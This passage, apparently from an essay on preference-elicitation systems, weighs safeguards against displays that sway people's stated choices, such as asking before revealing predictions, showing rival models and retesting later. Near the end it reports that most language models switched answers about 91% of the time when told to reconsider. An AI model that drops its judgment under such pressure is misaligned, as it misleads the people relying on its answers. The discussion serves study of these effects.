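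False predictions can also do harm, since the face experiments suggest that a person may adopt a preference she was tricked into. Researchers should tell people beforehand that some predictions are wrong, reveal which ones afterwards, and leave the affected answers out of the model. The warning may make people more careful than usual, so the test could understate how much they defer in everyday use.

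### Other safeguards

Most other safeguards are cheaper and don't involve any deception, but each detects something different.

| Safeguard | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for her choice before revealing the prediction | Whether she moved towards the model | Whether she moved for a good reason |
| Show two rival models | Whether she accepts a prediction only because it is the only one | Errors that both models share |
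| Ask again later without the display | Agreement that fades | A lasting preference that the display created |
| Keep the original answers | Gradual drift over many sessions | Errors in the original answers |

Asking the person for her choice before showing her the system's prediction adds one question per case. The system can also use her answer to test its predictions, as long as it leaves that answer out of the fitting. But once she has answered, she may defend her choice to look consistent. The system could reduce this pressure by asking about several cases before it reveals any predictions.

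Rival models are useful when her earlier answers don't determine which option she would choose. In the kidney example, one model might give more weight to years of life and predict A, while another gives more weight to waiting time and predicts B. If she sees both predictions and the reason for each, she can't simply agree with the system. The system should vary their order, because position alone can influence people. In an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson that Wu describes, people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, and nobody mentioned position as a reason.

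A later test should use the same cases and some new ones, with no predictions on the screen. If she now prefers B because of the longer wait, she should also give more weight to waiting time in pairs she hasn't seen before. People waver on hard cases anyway, so the system should compare how often she keeps a revised answer with how often people keep answers that no display has influenced. Rewording some of the questions also helps. Ghafouri and colleagues found that one person rated a request for help in dangerously overriding a nuclear reactor's controls 100 out of 100 for harm, but rated nearly the same request, worded differently, 0. Neither repetition nor rewording can reveal that someone has consistently misunderstood the question.

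If the system keeps people's original answers and records what was on the screen each time, it can undo a revision that doesn't last. It can also fit one model to the answers people gave before seeing any predictions and another to all the answers. If the two models make different predictions about a decision that matters, the system can ask the person about it again without showing either prediction.

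Wu's results suggest that language models playing the part of users would be a poor substitute for people in tests of these displays. When Wu calmly told 15 models that they had preferred the response they had rejected, nine of them almost never accepted this, unlike the human participants. But when Wu told models that the other response was much better and that they should reconsider, the typical model switched about 91% of the time. Tests on simulated users could therefore understate the risk that a display misleads people about what they chose, and overstate the risk that it pressures them into changing their minds.

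These checks take time, so a system should save them for close comparisons, where people waver most and mistakes do the most damage. When Wu reversed 30% of the comparisons used to train a reward model, the model still worked fairly well if the reversed comparisons were the clearest ones, but it learned almost nothing useful if they were the closest ones.
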